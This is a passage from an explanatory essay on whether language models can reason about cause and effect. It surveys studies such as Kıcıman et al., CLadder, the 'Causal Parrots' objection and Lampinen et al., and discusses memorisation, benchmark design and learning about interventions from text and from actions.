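Vafa and colleagues' results are consistent with the theorems. A planet's path is close to an ellipse, and Kepler described such orbits decades before Newton explained them. A network can therefore predict an undisturbed orbit from its shape and timing, with no notion of force. The training data never included a planet pushed off course, so training did not reward the network for learning what would happen then. The probe measures what a model learns readily from a few examples, and a network might contain information about forces that this kind of fine-tuning fails to use. Even so, near-perfect predictions are evidence of a causal model only if the test cases include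 changes that cannot be predicted without one.

### Causal questions in words

Language models can also answer causal questions directly. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two named variables causes the other, using a standard collection of real pairs. It was right 97% of the time, far more often than the best methods that use the data themselves. To check whether GPT-4 had memorised the collection, the researchers showed it parts of entries, and it could fill in about 60% of what was missing. The collection was therefore in its training text, so the 97% can't count as causal discovery.

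Later benchmarks are designed to rule out memorised answers in different ways. CLadder (2023) contains about 10,000 questions on association, intervention and counterfactuals, generated from causal graphs with calculated answers. Some use invented words or relationships that contradict common sense. GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. A prompt that led it through the steps of a causal calculation raised its score to 70%.

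*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) replaces familiar names with letters. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then asks whether a causal claim follows, a task much like running the PC algorithm by hand. The 17 models tested did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised the scores greatly, but they fell again when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the letters, because the models had learned shortcuts in the wording.

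Another way to control for memorisation is to test models on events that happened after their training ended. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) built questions from recent news articles, and models did clearly worse on them than on older causal benchmarks. The new questions may also be harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

These scores come from models that are now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what models can do in 2026. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) found that reasoning models did substantially better than earlier models on the test with lettered variables, and better still when prompts divided the problem into the stages of a discovery algorithm. This is progress at deriving causal conclusions from stated premises. In a hospital, however, the hard part is usually knowing whether the premises are true, for example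 whether anything else affects both care and survival. A benchmark can't measure that if its questions supply the graph or the independences.

### The causal parrots objection

Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models may talk about causality without being causal. On this view, a model learns to match questions with written statements about causes and repeats those statements, so there is no reason to expect correct answers about causal links that nobody has described.

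One reply is that people also get most of their causal knowledge from others. Few doctors have run a trial of aspirin, yet they know what it does and can use that knowledge to treat a new patient. If a language model combines reported facts correctly in a case nobody has described, the origin of the facts seems a weak reason to deny that it reasons about causes. The question is then whether models combine facts reliably, which benchmarks can partly test. The drop in performance when letters were changed supports Zečević and colleagues' conclusion about the models of 2023, but the later gains by reasoning models count against extending it to all language models.

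The objection remains strong for new or local facts. A model may have learned from text that doctors give urgent care to pneumonia patients with asthma, and so flag a hospital's prediction that asthma is protective. But it can't learn that way that one hospital's new software has stopped recording asthma.

### Learning about interventions from text and from actions

A system trained only to predict text can get beyond association. Its training data are observations of sentences, and some of those sentences report interventions. A report that researchers infected volunteers with flu and that many then developed a fever shows the direction of cause, which the clinic's records can't. A model that learns to predict such reports learns something about the effect of an intervention. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the experimenters supplied the information that observations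 of patients lack.

The model still depends on how well people ran and described those experiments. Text also contains many claims that confuse correlation with cause, and training to predict text rewards reproducing these claims as well as sound ones.

Actions are a more direct source of causal knowledge. A language model that can run programs can change one setting and run the program again. If the error disappears and nothing else changed, the new setting removed it. An agent can also learn from its own past actions if no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the result. Learning from records of other people's actions is riskier. A system that learned from hospital records could again conclude that asthma protects pneumonia patients.

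Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023) that a system can learn by imitation how to experiment. They trained agents on recordings of an expert that first intervened on variables to find out what affected what, then used the results to reach a goal. The agents could apply this strategy to causal links that had not appeared in training, as long as they could intervene themselves when tested.

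Such a procedure works only where an agent can try things safely and see the results soon. An agent that repairs software can run a test in seconds, but one that advises on pneumonia can't send patients with asthma home to find out whether asthma makes the illness more dangerous.
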